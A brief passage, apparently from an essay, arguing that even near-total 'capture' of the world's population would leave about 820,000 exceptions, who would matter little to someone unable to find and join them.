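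Refuting the claim that capture would be total offers little comfort, however. If capture reached 99.99% of the world's 8.2 billion people, there would still be 820,000 exceptions, about twice the number of Amish today. But they would make little difference to a girl born among everyone else unless she could find out about them and leave to join them.
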